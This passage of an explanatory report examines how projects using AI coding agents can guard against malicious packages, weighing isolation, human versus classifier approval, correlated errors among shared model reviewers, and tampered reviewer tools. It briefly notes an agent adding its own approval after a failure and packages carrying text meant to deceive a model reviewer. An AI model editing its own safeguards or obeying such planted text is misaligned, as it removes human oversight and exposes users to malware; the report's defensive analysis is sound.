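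The approvals are in package.json, the project's manifest, which coding agents routinely edit. If an agent can add an approval after its program fails, the safeguard again depends on the model's judgment, so the club should have a person check any change to the approvals.

### Isolation without credentials

The isolation Willison recommends for unattended agents also limits what a harmful package can do when an agent installs it. Nesbitt would also cut the network connection once the download is complete, so that a malicious script that runs has nothing to steal and no way to send data out, even if nobody has recognised the attack.

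Isolation protects the developer's computer but not necessarily the finished website, whose packages can still reach the membership list. The site can at least block connections to unfamiliar addresses, which would make stolen data harder to send out. The agent may also need a few passwords, for example to test payments, and Nesbitt advises giving it temporary ones that cover only the task.

The LiteLLM case shows another limit. Isolation protects only the projects that use it, and developers may skip it for a quick experiment.

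### Approval by a person or a model

A person can refuse a package that has passed every other check, for example because the club doesn't need it. But agents install too many packages for anyone to consider each one carefully. Bloom measured about 70 installations by agents per computer per month in large companies, and nearly 350 on some developers' machines, not counting transitive dependencies. Bloom sells protection against harmful packages, so its customers may not be typical. At 350 installations a month, a developer would have to answer about 16 requests every working day. Spending a minute on each would take almost six hours a month, and spending half an hour on each would take 175 hours, more than a full-time job.

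Developers may approve requests out of habit because there are so many, and the requests contain little information. A request to install a package as familiar as axios would have looked normal on the day of the attack.

Many coding agents ask for permission less often by using a classifier to decide which commands to allow. This saves time but replaces a person's judgment with a model's. A classifier given only an ordinary npm command has no more evidence than the developer of a problem with axios.

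Fixed rules are a better basis for automatic approval. The club could let its agent install anything already in the lockfile without asking, inside an isolated environment and with install scripts off. The developer would then have to decide only on requests for a new package, a change to the lockfile, permission to run an install script or an exception to the cooldown. These requests should be rare enough for the developer to read each one, along with the reviewer's verdict and the flagged code.

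## Many projects relying on the same reviewer

If a reviewer agent wrongly calls a package benign, the tennis club may install malware. If thousands of other projects use the same agent, it becomes a single point of failure, and they may all install the malware because of the same mistake.

The argument that delegated review creates a single point of failure has four premises. Many projects use the same few models and scanners. A package that gets past one copy of a model will get past the other copies. Different models make similar mistakes, so switching to another company's model offers little protection. And people stop checking packages themselves once a verdict exists. If all four are true, an attacker who gets past one reviewer gets past nearly all of them, and nobody is left to notice the attack.

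### How many projects share a model

JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers. Between May and July 2026, about 39% of them used Anthropic's Claude Code at work, 21% GitHub Copilot, 16% OpenAI's Codex and 12% Cursor. A weakness common to all copies of Claude Code could affect about two in five developers, or nearly half of those in the United States. JetBrains also sells coding tools, but the highest of these figures is for a competitor's product.

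The leader can change quickly. Copilot had led a year earlier with 29%, and Claude Code had only 18% in January 2026. A product's name also doesn't reliably show which model it runs. OpenCode ran a DeepSeek model in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, but it can run others, so two of its users may depend on different models. Different products may also run the same model.

The survey also covers agents that write code, so the market for package reviewers may look different. Among published reviewers, PyGuard used GPT-4.1, the update reviewer by Wyss and colleagues did best with GPT-4o, and MalTotal used DeepSeek-V3, which suggests that much package review relies on a few companies' models. Commercial scanners concentrate reviewing further. Datadog's reviewer reads a new release once, and every customer who uses that package depends on the same verdict.

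### Whether one deception works on every copy

If two projects give the same model the same package and prompt, they will usually get the same verdict, though the model's answers can vary slightly at random. If the second project reuses the first project's stored verdict, the two verdicts are identical because no model reviews the package again.

However, products that share a model usually give it different prompts and tools. Ryan and colleagues found that changing the prompt could turn a perfect reviewer into a useless one, so a package that deceives one product might not deceive another. An agent that can look up web addresses may also catch something that the same model would miss if it could only read the code.

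A new prompt may make a reviewer flag more code overall without changing which attacks it is most likely to miss. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems, using three styles of prompt. Changing the prompt barely affected which tests the programs failed together, but changing the model clearly did.

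### Whether different models make the same mistakes

In N-version programming, which long predates language models, several teams write the same program separately, and the system acts on the answer that most of the programs give. The method works best if the programs fail independently, because then two of them rarely fail at once.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Most of the programs passed more than 99.9% of a million random tests. But on 1,255 of the tests, at least two programs failed. The paper's statistics imply that independent failures would have produced about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

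The shared mistakes tended to be subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Programmers at both universities made some of the same mistakes, so separating the teams had not been enough to prevent this.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five agent products. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with an expected 115. Many of the faulty programs had the same error of drawing a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

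Taking the majority answer of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. The worst groups of three failed 419 times, evidently because their members shared a mistake, and voting can't correct a mistake that most of the programs make.

Nogueira and colleagues measured the loss. Majority votes among three programs raised the share of problems solved without a single failed test from 88% to 90%. This gain was 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought, and the figure fell to 27% when all three programs came from one model. Shared failures beyond chance also varied widely with the choice of models. On the researchers' measure, the least similar pair scored 0.80 and the most similar pairs of weak models scored 2.40.

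These experiments concern writing programs, whereas *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. That figure does not apply to package review, because the only wrong verdict on a malicious package is "benign", so two reviewers that both miss it always agree. Package review requires knowing how often both reviewers miss the same package, which the paper's main measure leaves out.

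They also found that more accurate models had more errors in common, even when the models came from different companies. If that held for package review, the best reviewers would be the least likely to catch each other's mistakes. But Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than weaker ones, so better reviewers might share either more of their errors or fewer.

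Models from different companies probably overlap. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that the companies train on much of the same public text, sometimes build on the same base models, and test against the same benchmarks. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) finds that models from 20 providers differ only within a narrow range.

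The best evidence from malicious packages weakly suggests the opposite. When Zhao and colleagues ran MalTotal with five different models, the results varied by programming language, so the models probably did not all miss the same packages. But overall scores don't measure how many packages all five models missed, which a project choosing a second reviewer would need to know.

### How much a second reviewer adds

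Suppose attackers publish 10,000 malicious packages, and the club's reviewer misses 4.5% of them, as Datadog's did in its test. The club adds a second reviewer that is equally good and refuses any package that either one flags. Call the miss rate of each reviewer *m*, and let *s* be the share of the possible improvement that the second one delivers, from 0 if it makes exactly the same mistakes to 1 if its mistakes are independent. Then

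share missed by both = *m* − *s* × (*m* − *m*²)

| Second reviewer | *s* | Packages missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Makes identical mistakes | 0 | 450 |
| Overlaps as much as programs from one model | 0.27 | 334 |
| Overlaps as much as programs from a mix of models | 0.43 | 265 |
| Overlaps slightly | 0.90 | 63 |
| Makes independent mistakes | 1 | 20 |

The values 0.27 and 0.43 come from Nogueira and colleagues, who measured votes among three programs, so they only illustrate the possible size of the effect. The table does show that the result is sensitive, since even a reviewer that delivers 90% of the possible improvement lets through three times as many packages as an independent reviewer.

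The overlap could also be larger for packages that attackers design to deceive models. Programs in the experiment shared more failures on edge cases, which are unusual inputs at the limits of what a problem allows. A carefully disguised package is also an unusual input, and the attacker chose it because it is hard to review.

A second reviewer is still worth having if it cuts the misses from 450 to 265. Running it costs little, but it adds alarms to check. If each reviewer has a false alarm rate of 1%, the booking product would get about 540 false alarms a year instead of 270, or fewer if both reviewers raise some of the same ones.

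### Whether people stop checking

The evidence for this premise is indirect. The research on automation bias that the AI Now Institute cites does not measure what developers do after a reviewer agent calls a package benign. A direct test would give the agent's verdicts to only some developers, then compare which other precautions each group keeps.

N-version programming is a precedent. According to Knight and Leveson, its supporters argued that each program could be less reliable than usual because voting among the programs would make up the difference, and that testers could skip checking outputs by hand as long as two programs agreed. One proposal was even to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists. People were planning to drop other checks before anyone had tested whether the voting worked as they assumed.

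At Datadog, researchers examine the packages that the reviewer flags, so nobody routinely looks at an attack it has missed. The reviewer did not replace human checking, because nobody could have read all those packages before. Judging by Hamer and colleagues' survey of Rust developers, most other projects also have little human reading for a reviewer to replace.

The club is more likely to lose a simple precaution that has become annoying, such as its cooldown. In Santos-Grueiro's count, a one-day cooldown missed 12% of the malicious releases, so replacing it with a reviewer that misses 4.5% of known malware looks like an improvement. But GPT-4.1 on its own missed about 21% of newer malicious packages, and replacing the cooldown with a reviewer like that would leave the club worse off. If the club kept the cooldown alongside this weaker reviewer and their misses were independent, only about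 2.6% of attacks would get through. These figures are rough because they come from different collections of attacks, but they show that the club loses safety only if the reviewer misses more attacks than the precaution it replaces.

### When the reviewer is the malicious code

Attackers can also tamper with a shared reviewer, because it is software that developers install. A reviewer they have tampered with could do more harm than one that only fails to stop an attack.

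On 29 October 2026, some users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, may have received an altered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension from Cursor's marketplace. Cursor's *Security notice* explains that the altered extension sent details about the user's computer to the attacker and tried to set up lasting remote access. On most machines the attacker could not have logged in, because the extension lacked the administrator rights it needed. Cursor warned that uninstalling the extension might not remove everything it left behind.

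Two weeks later, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traced the attack to a key Cursor had issued to a supplier, Fireworks. The attacker used it to copy old records of coding agent sessions, a few of which contained passwords and keys, and from there reached the cache that served the marketplace. The altered copies were available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one. Cursor also raised its count of affected versions from one to two.

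A reviewer could have read the extension's published code and correctly called it benign, because Open VSX, the registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace, never held the altered copies. Comparing the downloaded file's hash with the one from Open VSX would have revealed the difference. The tennis club's lockfile would not have revealed it, because it lists the project's packages and not the developer's tools.

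An older kind of scanner suffered a similar attack in March 2026. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), a public vulnerability record, an attacker with stolen credentials published a harmful release of the security scanner Trivy. The attacker also substituted credential-stealing code for 76 of the 77 published versions of a GitHub Actions step that runs Trivy, so even projects that had deliberately stayed on an older version could receive it. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026) reports that the same campaign later spread to LiteLLM and tools from the security company Checkmarx. Scanners are attractive targets because projects often run them where they can reach the projects' passwords.

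*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) described the general problem. Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, had altered a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The altered compiler added a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program, and added the same alterations to any new version of itself. After that, the source code of both programs no longer had to contain any sign of the backdoor. Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code protects people who can't trust the tools that handle it.

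A reviewer agent would be another tool that many projects rely on. An attacker who controlled it could make it call every package benign, and developers would see nothing wrong in the verdicts. Isolating the reviewer and allowing it only to read packages would limit the damage to false verdicts.

### Shared points of failure that already exist

Open source software depended on shared parts before anyone used reviewer agents. Zimmermann and colleagues found that a few hundred npm maintainers could each affect thousands of packages. Everyone who runs npm audit relies on the same advisories, so if a vulnerability isn't listed, the tool misses it for everyone. The faulty check in npm's trusted publishing also exposed many projects at once. A shared reviewer therefore poses a familiar kind of risk, and in one respect a milder one. A hijacked registry can send out malware, while a misled reviewer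 only lets through malware that would have arrived without any review.

A central reviewer also makes some problems easier to fix. When Doutre and colleagues found that Datadog's cheap model accepted web addresses imitating the company's own, they generated a list of likely imitations and had a program compare every address with it. That one change improved all later reviews, whereas correcting the same mistake among thousands of human reviewers would mean reaching each of them. Datadog's researchers also add the flagged packages they have checked to the data they use to improve the reviewer. Similarly, Cursor could stop the altered extension for everyone by removing it from one place.

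Somebody has to notice a mistake before it can be fixed, though, and that is less likely when many projects share a reviewer. Two projects that get different verdicts from different reviewers have a reason to look more closely, but they have no such reason if every project gets the same wrong verdict. Once the mistake is found, the operator also has to withdraw any stored verdicts and tell projects that have already installed the package. Datadog could do this quickly for node-ipc, but nobody can warn projects about a backdoor that hasn't been found.

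Central correction therefore works well against short, noisy attacks, but helps much less when the attacker is patient, as in the attack on XZ Utils.

### Who chooses and who approves

The simplest arrangement is to let one coding agent both choose and approve a package. When the agent approves the tennis club's calendar package, it has already read whatever led it to choose that package. If the vendor's documentation listed a package that a stranger had registered, the agent may approve the package based on the same false information that led it to choose it. The agent is also under instructions to finish the calendar feature, and refusing the package would get in the way.

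Having a separate reviewer approve packages removes some of these problems. The club can start the reviewer in a new session, without the coding agent's conversation, and give it the package's code and read-only permissions. The coding agent can't install anything until the reviewer has approved it. This is useful even if both run on the same model, because the reviewer doesn't see false claims that the coding agent read on a website, though it still sees any inside the package.

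The club would do better to use another company's model for the reviewer. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when a coding agent and its reviewer come from one model family, the chance that both miss an error approaches the chance that one of them does. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models, the graders gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. This bias was worse when the two models came from the same company or model family. A reviewer from another company may cost no more, and even a partial reduction in shared mistakes is worth having.

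Under the third arrangement, a package must pass several different kinds of checks before it is installed. Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers work out how backup parts could fail together and change the design to prevent it, rather than relying on chance differences between the parts. For packages, this means choosing checks that fail for different reasons. Text that deceives a model has no effect on a cooldown, and an attacker who avoids install scripts may still have to get malicious code past the reviewer. Any one of a cooldown, a block on install scripts and a careful reading of plain-crypto-js could have kept the axios attack out of the club's project, even if the other two had failed.

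Different kinds of checks can still share a weakness. A patient attacker can outlast a cooldown, build a good reputation and hide code where reviewers rarely look, as Jia Tan did with XZ Utils. Every check that can block a package also causes delays or false alarms, so a small project may not want many of them.

The tennis club can keep the third arrangement simple. Its package manager can enforce the cooldown, the lockfile and the block on install scripts for free. A reviewer from a different company than the coding agent's can read new packages and updates, and the developer can look at whatever it flags. But the package manager then enforces all the fixed rules, so if someone tampered with it, they could all be switched off at once. A company can reduce that risk by applying the cooldown on a separate server, as Jurković's did. The club has one developer and one computer, so it will probably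 have to trust its package manager.
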